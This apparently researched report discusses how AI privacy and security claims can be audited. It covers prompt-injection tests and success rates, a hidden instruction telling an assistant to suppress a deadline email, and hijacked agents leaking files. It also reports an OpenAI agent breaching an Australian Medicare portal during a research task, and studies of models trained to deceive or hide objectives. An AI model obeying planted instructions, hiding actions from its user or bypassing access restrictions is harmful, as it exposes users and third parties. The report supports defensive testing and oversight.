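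Connected services can also leak conversations by accident. Starting in September 2025, ChatGPT prompts turned up in Google Search Console, which shows website owners which searches led to their pages. According to *Oddest ChatGPT leaks yet*, outside investigators blamed a faulty prompt box that made ChatGPT run a web search for nearly everything people typed into it. They inferred this from what they could see, so OpenAI's log of outgoing searches would be better evidence. Security testing covers leaks through planted instructions.

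Finally, a court or the police may demand the chat. The man might never hear of it, so an auditor should ask for the register of legal demands and check what the company handed over in response to each.

### Shared chats that became searchable

In 2025 OpenAI let ChatGPT users share a conversation through a link and tick a box to make it discoverable by search engines. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had indexed more than 4,500 of these chats, some of them highly personal. 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google* reported that one researcher had collected nearly 100,000, including confidential contracts and questions about users' relationships.

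OpenAI withdrew the option around the start of August. According to MediaPost's *OpenAI Flips Switch After Google Indexes Private Chats In Search*, its security chief called the option "a short-lived experiment" and pointed out that users had to opt in, but the company had decided it was too easy to share things by accident. OpenAI asked search engines to remove the pages, and Google removed tens of thousands.

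That didn't get rid of the copies. Digital Digging's *ChatGPT Confessions gone?* (2025) describes 110,000 ChatGPT conversations that were still in the Internet Archive, a public library of old web pages. The archive's director said that OpenAI hadn't asked the archive to remove them, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats Readable* covers shared chats from several companies in the same archive. King and colleagues found that Amazon also let search engines index shared chats, though without the user's name.

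An auditor who only compared OpenAI's conduct with its policy might have found nothing wrong, because users had ticked the box. Two better checks would not have required the developer's help. The auditor could have asked volunteers what they thought the box did. The auditor could also have shared a chat containing a made-up phrase, searched for the phrase a few weeks later, then withdrawn the link and searched again.

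### The order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other publishers brought similar cases. The publishers wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. On May 13, 2025, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs it would otherwise delete.

OpenAI's policy was to erase a deleted chat within 30 days unless it had legal or security reasons to keep it. In *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), OpenAI said the order to keep deleted chats covered its Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and most customers who used its models through their own software. The order didn't cover the Enterprise and Edu plans, or business customers under a "zero data retention" agreement, whose chats OpenAI never stored. The policy's legal exception allowed OpenAI to keep the chats, but nobody could have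 known from reading it that there would be such an order or that the order would last four and a half months.

The parties also dispute whether OpenAI kept them all. In a July 2026 request for sanctions, the publishers (News Plaintiffs, 2026) allege that OpenAI kept deleting chats after the order, and that it had to replace more than a million chats in a sample of 20 million because the originals were gone. OpenAI has accused them of trying to "rewrite history" (MLex, *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’*, 2026). A user who deleted a chat that summer therefore can't tell from public statements whether it still exists. OpenAI's deletion records might settle the question.

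OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on September 26, 2025. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still required the company to keep the chats it had already preserved, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The company also had to keep saving chats from accounts linked to websites the publishers had named. OpenAI says only a small, audited legal and security team can open the stored data.

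In January 2026, meanwhile, a district judge upheld an order for OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million other chats with identifying details removed. OpenAI had offered to search for the chats involving the publishers and hand over only those, but the magistrate judge had rejected that, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. In March she ordered OpenAI to produce a further 88 million, as Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026) report in *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases*. At the start of November 2026, the court had still not ruled on the main question, whether OpenAI infringed copyright, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

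### Tests from outside and evidence from inside

An outsider can record what an app sends to the developer's servers, but not what happens to it there. If an employee reads the chat or the company passes it on, nothing shows up on the phone.

Users can also ask a company for their data. California gives residents a right to know what a company has collected about them, and European law gives a similar right of access. An auditor who has kept a copy of everything typed into a test account can check the company's reply for gaps. But the company will normally answer by looking up the account, so its reply will probably omit any copies it has disconnected from the account, such as Google's reviewed chats.

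Seeded accounts are better at catching leaks to the outside world. The auditor opens accounts under invented names, puts a different made-up detail in each, and later searches for those details on the web and in other accounts. A match is strong evidence of a leak because the auditor used each detail only once and can trace it to one product. Finding no match is much weaker evidence, particularly about training, because a model can be trained on a phrase and show no sign of it, as with the rarest canaries in Smart Compose.

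To go further, the auditor needs access logs, deletion records, training-data lineage and interviews with staff. The lawsuit suggests the interviews could be difficult. The publishers say OpenAI claimed for two years that it couldn't readily search its chat logs for their articles, and that the truth came out only in April 2026, when the court made a company witness testify a second time. Even if the publishers are only partly right, an auditor without a court's powers shouldn't rely on whichever spokesperson the company offers. It would be safer to question the engineers who run the storage systems and check their answers against the code.

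### A deletion audit

To check a promise that deleted chats are gone within 30 days, an auditor would first list every place where a chat can end up. At OpenAI, according to the publishers' filing, the list would include searchable tables that hold recent chats for 30 days, a compressed long-term archive, and a separate collection of 78 million de-identified conversations. The auditor would also list the data under court order, backups, reviewers' files, memory notes and training sets.

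Well before the audit, the auditor opens a few hundred accounts that staff can't tell from ordinary ones and plants an odd phrase in each chat. A phrase like "the accordion in the bath" would work better than a fake name or phone number, which the company's software may remove when it de-identifies chats. (An AI tool made more than 19 billion redactions in OpenAI's first version of the 20-million-chat sample, and the judge called that version unusable.) Some chats should trigger a safety filter or create a memory, and others should be old enough to have moved into the long-term archive.

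Before deleting anything, the auditor searches every store for the phrases. If this search misses chats that should be there, a later search can't reliably show that deleted chats are gone. The auditor then deletes half the chats, waits 30 days and searches again by phrase and account number. This search should still find the other half.

Compressed archives may be the hardest part to check. In August 2025 an OpenAI engineer declared that he knew of no earlier effort to pull individual records from the company's main offline storage, although the publishers dispute his account of what OpenAI could do. If a company can't find a single chat in an archive, the auditor should ask how it deletes one. The company might rewrite the whole archive from time to time, or it might encrypt each chat with a separate key and destroy that key on request. In the second case, the auditor has to look for other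 copies of the key.

Staff may spot the planted accounts and handle them more carefully, so the auditor should also take a random sample of real users' deletion requests and trace each one through every data store. Any chat that survives needs an explanation. If a court order requires the company to keep it, the company hasn't broken its promise, but the auditor should still publish the number of such chats.

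A clean result would cover only the stores on the list, and an old export on an engineer's laptop might not be on it. The audit couldn't check copies that have left the company, such as the pages in the Internet Archive or the chats that went to the publishers' lawyers. If the developer trained a model on the man's bank letter before he deleted it, the model might still reproduce parts of it, and a search of the databases wouldn't reveal this. The audit also couldn't show that chats users delete next month will be erased, since a court could order the company to keep them.

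## How is the security of a deployed model tested?

Deleting every chat on time doesn't protect users if an attacker gets to the chats first. To test for this, an auditor has to decide which attackers to consider, because a system that keeps out a curious teenager may not keep out a criminal gang. The likely attacker also depends on which part of the system is being tested, since anyone who can write text that the model will read can try to fool it, but copying its weights requires getting into the company's computers.

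| Layer | Likely attacker | Test | Measure | Evidence the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's resistance to hostile input | Anyone who can put text in front of the model | Skilled people or automated attackers try to redirect the model, and revise their attempts when they fail | Attack success rate, for a stated attacker and number of attempts | Records of all attempts, including failures; the version tested; which defences were on |
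| The software and tools around the model | Hackers, other users, or nobody, if the assistant oversteps by itself | Authorised attempts to break in; trial tasks in a mock environment | What a misbehaving assistant can reach, and how soon the company notices | A list of tools and permissions; network logs; incident records |
| Weights and user data on company systems | Criminals, dishonest staff, foreign intelligence services | Mock thefts; a review of everyone and everything with access | The most capable attacker the defences should stop | Access lists and logs; supplier lists; results of earlier mock thefts |

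### Prompt injection

Suppose a woman asks her assistant whether she has any urgent emails. One message looks like an ordinary advertisement but includes a line telling AI assistants to mark another email, about her contract deadline, as read and leave it out of the summary. The assistant does so, the summary looks fine, and she misses the deadline. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar scenario from a public competition to attack AI models.

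The line in the advertisement is a prompt injection, meaning text planted in a document, message or web page that a model treats as an instruction. It differs from a jailbreak in that the user is the victim, not the person trying to get the model to break its rules.

The weakness comes from how agents (assistants that can take actions, such as sending mail) receive text. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates AI models, explains in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, that agents generally combine the developer's trusted instructions with emails, files and web pages in a single input. The model has to work out from the text itself which parts to obey.

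Prompt injection turns a security weakness into a privacy problem because the assistant already has permission to read its user's mail and send messages on the user's behalf. An attacker who steers the assistant can use those permissions without needing a password or a software bug. When CAISI planted instructions to send all of a user's cloud files to an unknown recipient, the agent it was testing often followed them.

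Attackers already try prompt injections on real websites. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, collected injections from pages that a browser agent had visited between September 2025 and September 2026. They removed duplicates and doubtful cases and used the rest to build 32,187 test pages. Several of the researchers work at Perplexity, an AI search company.

### What an attack success rate depends on

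The usual measure of resistance is

attack success rate = successful attacks / attempted attacks

In the competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 (about 3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, also gave the user a reply that didn't reveal it.

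Other testers count scenarios instead of attempts. They give the attacker k tries at each scenario and record it as broken if any of them works:

attack success rate within k attempts = scenarios broken within k attempts / all scenarios

The two rates can be very different for the same model. At an average of roughly 21,000 attempts per model, a 0.5% success rate means about a hundred successes, and the attacker may need only one. The percentage is therefore hard to interpret without the number of attempts.

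Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes attack success rates for one attempt and for 15. Attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% with 15. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, they succeeded 3.1% of the time with one attempt and 20.0% with 15. If each attempt on Sol had had the same independent 3.1% chance, at least one of 15 attempts would have succeeded about 38% of the time. The lower result suggests that some scenarios are much easier to break than others, so repeated attempts help in those and achieve little in the rest. An auditor can't calculate the rate for 15 attempts from the rate for one, and has to run all 15.

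The test setting matters at least as much. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A developer could truthfully advertise the 0% success rate from the coding environment, but that figure would be of no use to a customer who wants the model to operate a desktop.

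The attack success rate also rises with the attacker's skill. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used AI models as attackers. With up to 150 tries per scenario against Gemini 3.7 Flash, Gemini 3.8 Flash succeeded in 30% of scenarios and the stronger Gemini 4 Argon in 69%. An audit that uses an older model as the attacker may therefore pass a system that a newer, stronger one can break.

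Attackers also do better when they know how a defence works. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked a defence that relied on a hidden prompt. They succeeded 76% of the time without knowing about the defence and 95% when they knew exactly how it worked. Auditors should normally assume that the attacker knows, since companies describe their defences in papers and staff change jobs.

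An auditor should report the success rate for each malicious task separately, because an average can hide the worst outcomes. CAISI averaged success rates across five malicious tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to an untrusted address, to stealing a user's largest files and demanding a ransom. The average was 57% on one attempt and 80% over 25 attempts, but rates for individual tasks differed widely. A low rate for stealing files could matter more than a high rate for sending harmless emails.

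A low attack success rate can also mean that a defence blocks harmless content, since a filter that blocks every web page has a rate of zero. Chen and colleagues asked general-purpose models to say which pages contained a prompt injection. The model with the best overall score, GPT-6 Astra, wrongly flagged about one harmless page in seven. Some models also recognised an injection when told to look for one, but followed the same injection while carrying out a task. Auditors therefore need to measure false alarms too, and a good detection score doesn't prove that an agent resists attacks.

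### Attackers who adapt to the defence

The easiest test is to replay a fixed list of old attacks, but developers can train their models to resist that list, and a real attacker who fails will try something else. In an adaptive test, the attacker uses the result of each attempt to adjust the next one to the defence. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences this way. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the 12. CAISI also measured both fixed and adaptive attacks, as did Chen and colleagues.

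| Tester | Target | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | An agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11% | 81% |
| Nasr and colleagues | Two defences that add text to the model's prompt | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Nasr and colleagues | A model that its developers had trained to resist injections | 2% | 96% |
| Chen and colleagues | Several browser agents | A few percent | 79% on average, up to 95% |

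The scenarios and budgets differ between rows, so the table can't be used to rank the targets. The important comparison is between the last two columns, which differ greatly in every row.

Newer models resist attacks better. Kurakin and colleagues report that by autumn 2026, attacks people had devised in the competition worked less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. To find out whether the problem was solved, they built 100 scenarios in which an agent works on a task with software tools. They then gave 16 cooperating AI agents up to 320 tries at planting an instruction that would make the working agent use an unrelated tool. The attacking agents shared notes and could see one another's best attempts.

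Attacks on the most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, succeeded in 13% of the scenarios within 150 tries and in 34% by the end of the test. They succeeded in 90% of scenarios against Gemini 3.8 Flash and in 99% against each of the three open-weight models tested, whose weights anyone can download: Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

These figures probably overstate the danger to someone using a finished product. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the filters that normally surround Gemini, and the planted instructions called for harmless actions, which a model has less reason to refuse than a request to steal files. But the results show that known attacks can succeed against a model less than 1% of the time while a patient and capable attacker succeeds 34% of the time.

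People may still find weaknesses that automated attackers miss. In 2025 Nasr and colleagues compared the two on a subset of their scenarios. The automated search succeeded in 69% of them and the human participants together succeeded in all of them, though the comparison was uneven because more than 500 people took part. An auditor with a few weeks and a small team can't recruit that many people, which is one reason to draw on competitions as well.

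Competition results go out of date quickly. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company Gray Swan had run its injection competition six times by August 2026. Old attacks can also make a strong model look more secure than it is. In CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, attacks that had beaten the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but not the other way round. An auditor who reuses attacks that worked on a weak model will therefore learn little about a strong one.

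Even a good adaptive test can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken", as Nasr and colleagues put it. An audit report should therefore state the testers' budget, how many attempts they made and what they knew about the defence.

### The US government's evaluation of DeepSeek

In September 2025 CAISI published a security assessment of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. It compared three of them (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). It used 19 public and private benchmarks to measure performance, cost, security and political bias.

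For the hijacking test, CAISI had agents carry out tasks in a simulated environment that contained malicious instructions. Agents running R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow those instructions than agents running leading American models. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. In a separate test with a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

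Both gaps are too large to dismiss as noise, but a buyer can't tell from "12 times" how often the agent fails. The failure rates could be 6% and 0.5%, or 60% and 5%. Because the benchmarks are private, DeepSeek couldn't have trained its models to pass them, but outsiders can't easily repeat the tests.

The politics around the evaluation gave readers reason to distrust it. A White House plan had directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and in the announcement the Secretary of Commerce said that "American AI dominates". Hartford's *The Demonization of DeepSeek* accuses NIST of turning open science into a security scare and points out that the evaluation contains no evidence of malicious code, backdoors or data exfiltration in DeepSeek's models. That is a fair objection to citing the evaluation as proof that DeepSeek spies on its users. It doesn't undermine the hijacking result, because an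 agent that follows a stranger's instructions can leak a user's password without any backdoor.

In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) criticizes CAISI more broadly for depending on voluntary agreements with developers and concentrating on national security, and argues that independent evaluators should also cover concerns such as data privacy. The DeepSeek evaluation supports this criticism, since none of its key findings concerns what the company does with users' chats, which an ordinary user might well want to know first.

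Most of CAISI's newer evaluations have less to do with whether a model is safe to use. CAISI's (2026) assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May, covered capability and cost. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published in July, covered how well that model could attack other systems and found that its safeguards did not stop it from trying. This matters to the model's potential victims, but it doesn't show whether users' own data is safe.

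CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), also from July, is an exception. It covers an open-weight model from another Chinese developer. The evaluators hid instructions in emails, calendar events and documents and tried 31 publicly available attacks, choosing the best ones on a separate set of scenarios before the real test. None hijacked the model. They then used an automated attacker that adapted to each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to resist it for longer than other open-weight models did, but not for as long as the closed American models. This second test covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering it.

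CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was "probably" more robust than other open-weight models. The model's perfect score on public attacks should be read even more cautiously, because the next version, GLM-5.3, failed in 99 of the 100 scenarios that Kurakin and colleagues used a few months later. The versions and tests differed, but the perfect score would be a good guide to GLM-5.2's robustness only if GLM-5.3 had become far less robust.

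CAISI also ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers with no added filters, while the American models had their usual filters on. This is a reasonable comparison for a company that plans to download the model and run it unchanged. It is less useful to someone who chats with GLM on Z.ai's own service, where CAISI warns that results might differ, especially on security.

### Tools, permissions and the Medicare breach

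Much of the testing of the software around the model is ordinary security work. Testers try to get into other people's accounts, guess links to private chats and exploit errors in the code, like the 2023 bug that exposed the titles of ChatGPT users' conversations. When the assistant is an agent, testers also assess how much damage it could do if a prompt injection succeeded.

An auditor can test whether the software limits the harm from a prompt injection without finding an injection that works. In a test account, the auditor tells the assistant to do what an attacker would want, such as forwarding the whole inbox to a new address, and sees whether the software prevents it. If the software requires the user's approval before any mail goes to a new address, cleverer wording in an injection won't remove that requirement. The result depends less on the testers' skill than an attack success rate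 does. The protection still depends on users reading what they approve, and someone who gets thirty such requests a day may stop reading them.

Kurakin and colleagues also conclude that companies shouldn't rely only on making the model more resistant. To judge the other defences, the auditor needs a full list of the assistant's tools, what each one can reach, and which actions require approval. The auditor also has to test the finished product. Gray Swan has begun a three-week public contest in which people attack agents in the software that companies deploy.

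These tests all assume that somebody is attacking. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare Statistics Portal, a website of Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened public and non-public files, according to Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026). Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026) reports that the agent had been working on a health research task. Australia's prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

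An auditor who tested only the model could easily have missed this risk. A low attack success rate shows that the model resists other people's instructions, but an agent can also go too far in carrying out a legitimate request. The same model might say in a chat window that it would never enter a restricted site, but the auditor could not see there what it does when it has a browser, a research question and access to a badly protected server. The breach also harmed a third party, the Australian government, which had no agreement with the agent's user and would have gotten little help from OpenAI's promises to its customers.

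A better test would give the agent ordinary research tasks on a network of mock websites, some of which hold useful files behind weak protection. The auditor would record every request the agent sends and count how often the agent bypasses a restriction instead of stopping or asking. Because an agent may behave differently on the real internet, the auditor should also sample the logs of real tasks and check whether the software around the agent limits which sites it can reach and what it can do there.

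The company's response to a breach also needs testing. Kobie (2026) reports for the technology news site IT Pro that officials were furious with OpenAI for taking months to disclose the breach. The government may have caused some of the delay, since Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that reveal delays in Canberra. An auditor could separate the company's delay from the government's by recording when each incident happened, when the company noticed it, and when the company told the people affected.

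### Theft of the weights

Filters don't help once someone has copied a model's weights, so the company has to prevent the theft. The best-known scale for rating this protection is in *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), a report for RAND, an American research institute. It defines five security levels, each by the kind of attacker it should withstand.

| Security level | Attacker it should withstand |
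|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and dishonest insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those agencies |

The scale is based on a list of 38 ways to steal weights and estimates of which attackers could manage each one, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*. Irregular, a security company, was summarizing work that its chief executive co-authored. Many of the methods involve no hacking. Examples in Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* include bribery, extortion, getting an accomplice hired, and an armed break-in.

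An auditor can test the lower security levels fairly directly by hiring professionals to attempt a theft. At SL3, the auditor could also give one tester an ordinary employee's access and see how far that person gets. At SL5, the auditor has to rely mostly on inspection, because a hostile intelligence service can't be hired for a test and a company is unlikely to let an auditor blackmail its engineers. The auditor would check how many people can reach the weights, whether any one of them could copy the files alone, whether files that large could leave the network unnoticed, and which suppliers have access to the machines.

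The security levels that companies have reached aren't publicly stated anywhere, according to the speaker in *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights published by the research group FAR.AI. The speaker can offer only an estimate. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which details the requirements for the highest level, is a first revision, so a company that claimed SL5 today would be claiming to meet a standard that is still being developed. Nevo argues that market forces won't get companies to SL5, although companies have strong reasons to protect their intellectual property.

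Keeping the details secret is sensible, since a published list of weaknesses would help thieves. Keeping the security level secret is harder to justify, because an auditor could report that a company's protection was consistent with SL3, for example, without describing any specific safeguards. This doesn't apply to open-weight models, because their developers have already released the weights.

A security level for a model's weights doesn't carry over to users' conversations. Weights are files that a company can confine to a few machines, while chats pass through filters, backups, reviewers' screens and memory notes. RAND faced a similar difficulty when it adapted the scale to trade secrets about how to build AI. That knowledge is scattered across code, documents and people's heads, so RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) uses a separate set of levels and lists 44 attack methods.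 No equally well-known scale exists for chats. SOC 2 and ISO 27001 cover some of the relevant controls, but neither specifies how capable an attacker the controls should stop. An auditor would have to decide that for each place where chats are kept, starting with the least protected, because a company could protect its weights from foreign spies and still leave a customer's bank letter on a contractor's laptop.

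## How much access and how many tests does an auditor need?

The access and the number of tests an audit needs depend on the claim it has to check. An auditor who can only chat with the model might, within an afternoon, catch it reciting a stranger's address, but would never find the bank letter on the contractor's laptop.

### What each kind of access can settle

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access. With black-box access, the auditor can send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internals, such as the probability it gives each possible next token, or some of its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes to produce an answer). White-box access covers everything inside the model, including the weights, and lets the auditor fine-tune it. "Outside-the-box" access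 covers material outside the model, such as training data, source code, documents and the results of the company's own tests. Brundage and colleagues also list system logs and interviews with staff.

These lists cover AI risks in general. To check developers' privacy and security claims, an auditor could use each kind of access roughly as follows.

| Access | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
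|---|---|---|
| Black-box | That a leak or a prompt injection is possible, once the auditor has produced one | Whether it happens in cases nobody tried; almost anything about stored chats |
| Output probabilities | How likely the model is to reproduce a given address; how it ranks a canary | Whether the address was in the training data |
| Internal activations | Possibly, whether the model still holds information it no longer gives out | Where the information came from |
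| Weights | What a thief could extract; whether "unlearned" data returns after fine-tuning | What the filters and tools do in the finished product |
| Training data | Whether a leaked address was there to memorise; whether an opted-out user's chats are in the data | Whether the model would ever repeat them |
| Documents | What the company promises, and who is supposed to have access to what | Whether anyone follows the documents |
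| Logs | Who opened a chat, when the company deleted it, which sites an agent visited | Events that the company doesn't log |
| Staff | Where unlisted copies might be; how people handle exceptions | Anything the staff don't know or won't say |

A privacy auditor who had to choose would usually learn more from a company's logs and training data than from the model's weights, which companies guard closely. An auditor can check few of the claims that matter to ordinary users by examining the weights, because promises about deletion, opt-outs and staff access depend on how the company's databases and staff handle user data. The weights are more useful for checking what a model has memorised and for finding attacks on it.

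Access also includes time, since an evaluator who gets a model on Monday and has to report on Friday can do little with its activations. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) therefore describe access by what the evaluator can do with the model, what the company reveals about it, and how long the evaluation lasts. They combine these into three levels, which they hope will clarify the "appropriate" access that an EU code of practice calls for but doesn't define.

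At Access Level 1 (AL1), the evaluator has black-box access, including to versions without safety training and with the filters switched off. The company also provides the standing instructions and some basic information about training and safeguards. AL2 adds output probabilities, fine-tuning and details of how the company ran its own tests. AL3 adds activations, full access to the filters, a detailed breakdown of the training data and complete internal reports. Evaluators get at least 20 business days at the first two levels and longer at AL3. Charnock and colleagues don't treat model access, information and time as interchangeable. Some backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input switches on) would be very hard to find by black-box testing, even with all the training data.

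The levels were designed for tests of dangerous capabilities, such as helping with cyberattacks, and they fit privacy badly. At AL3 the company reveals its rules about which employees may access its systems, but no level lists the logs of who opened users' chats or the records of what the company deleted. An evaluator could have everything at AL3 and still be unable to check a thirty-day deletion promise. A regulator that copied these levels into a privacy audit would leave out those logs and deletion records, which it would need most.

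Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators who can see a model's output probabilities need fewer samples. This also applies to measuring extraction, since a tester who can see the probabilities doesn't have to prompt the model repeatedly. Companies have a reason to hesitate, because the probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design, but there are ways to protect such secrets during an audit.

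### The case against black-box audits

Casper and colleagues point out that a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 different 100-token prompts. Testers therefore have to guess which ones matter, and they tend to miss failures with unusual triggers, such as backdoors and jailbreaks.

Black-box testers can't examine the parts of a system separately, so they can't tell whether a refusal comes from the model or from a filter. A developer who knows the test questions can correct the answers to those questions without fixing the fault behind them.

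White-box access lets testers search for attacks more efficiently. They can compute gradients, which indicate how a small change to each part of the input would affect the output, and use them to work towards a successful prompt instead of trying prompts blindly. Keeping the weights secret doesn't fully protect a company from this technique. According to Casper and colleagues, several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from using gradients to build an attack on an open model and then trying it on the closed one. An auditor without the weights can do the same, but an attack built on one model may not work on another.

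The paper's conclusions are milder than its title. Casper and colleagues say that white-box and outside-the-box access allow substantially more scrutiny than black-box access alone, and they ask auditors to disclose what access they had. Three of them worked at Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models and so has an interest in how much access auditors get.

Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit, because querying a system provides concrete evidence of how that particular system behaves, which documents can't provide. This is compatible with the previous view, since an auditor can need both the product and what lies behind it.

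### Trading access for data and computing power

Neither argument puts a value on access. If a company refuses to show an auditor the inside of its model, could the auditor make up for it by running more tests? Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, published an experiment on this in November. (Cen is the same researcher who argued for black-box access as a minimum.)

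They replaced the human auditor with a "probe", a small neural network trained to give a verdict based on whatever an auditor could see. They varied how deep the probe's access to the model went, how many queries or transcripts it had, and how large it was, which stood for computing power. They trained and tested probes for every combination, with 64 runs of each, and looked for combinations that scored equally well. If less access and more data give the same score as more access and less data, an auditor can trade one for the other.

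| Task | Models audited | Question for the probe | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 1,650 small classifiers | How far apart are the model's average predictions for two groups? | More queries and a larger probe |
| Manipulation | 1,500 small classifiers | Did the developer report the model's real answer, or its answer to a different input? | Deeper access |
| Lie detection | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | Is this reply a lie? | Seeing one hidden layer |

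A hidden layer is a stage of calculation between a model's input and its output. The researchers gave the probe access to the hidden layers one at a time, starting with the one nearest the output.

In the fairness task, the probe used 4 to 100 queries to estimate the gap between two groups in the model's average probability of predicting "yes". A model that averages 60% for one group and 45% for the other has a gap of 0.15. More queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smaller probes. A larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, and deeper access by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so an auditor who can see the outputs mainly needs more of them.

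The manipulation task gave nearly the opposite result. The simulated developer answered some queries dishonestly by returning the model's response to a similar-looking case with the opposite verdict. A probe given only the final yes or no did no better than chance (an AUC of about 0.5), however much data or computing power it had. Access to the raw score behind the answer raised the AUC by 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer added another 0.06, and the first hidden layer another 0.05. More data helped up to about 100 queries per model, but mostly when the probe had access to the model's internals.

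The lie-detection test used transcripts in which a language model had been instructed either to be truthful or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and got a statement wrong that it otherwise got right. The probe was given the question and the reply but not the instruction. With 3,000 transcripts and no access to the model's internals, it reached an average AUC of 0.90. With only 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, it reached 0.92, so thirty times as much data didn't quite make up for the lack of a single layer. With both the layer and the 3,000 transcripts, it reached 0.98, and further layers added almost nothing.

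The averages hide differences between models. The probe scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral when it used only the reply text, and for Mistral more data could replace the missing layers. An access rule that suited one model might require too much or too little access for another.

The probes also did much worse on kinds of lie they hadn't trained on. With full access and the most data, the average AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one new kind, where a model under pressure picks a different answer from its usual one, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than chance. Training on more transcripts often made results on new kinds slightly worse, probably because the probes became too specialised in the kinds they had trained on.

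None of the three tasks was a privacy or security audit. Two used tiny classifiers with five inputs each, and the third used lies from a research dataset. These results therefore don't show how many extra queries would replace access to the weights when testing for leaked addresses. Goyal and colleagues also point out that their scores are a lower bound, since a better probe might score higher with the same resources.

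The reasons behind the results are more likely to apply to privacy and security than the numbers are. An auditor can measure how often a chatbot gives out addresses in ordinary use from its outputs, as with the fairness gap, so more queries should be a reasonable substitute for access. Leaks are rare, though, so the auditor would need far more than 100 queries. Catching a developer who quietly serves a safer model during an audit is closer to the manipulation task, because the replies will look fine by design and the auditor needs other evidence to detect the switch. A leak detector built using canaries may miss memorised medical notes, just as the lie detector failed on new lies.

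Such trades also have a limit. Goyal and colleagues varied only factors that concern the model, and an auditor cannot make up for a missing deletion log by querying a chatbot, however many queries they run.

### Evidence from auditing games

In an auditing game, one group hides something in a model and another group tries to find it. Goyal and colleagues and *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) both describe a game that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. The organisers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and conceal it. Three of the four teams found the objective, and the team that failed had only black-box access.

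This supports Casper and colleagues, but it isn't strong evidence for white-box access in particular. The successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so this result alone doesn't show which made the difference. The only black-box team might also have been unlucky or less skilled.

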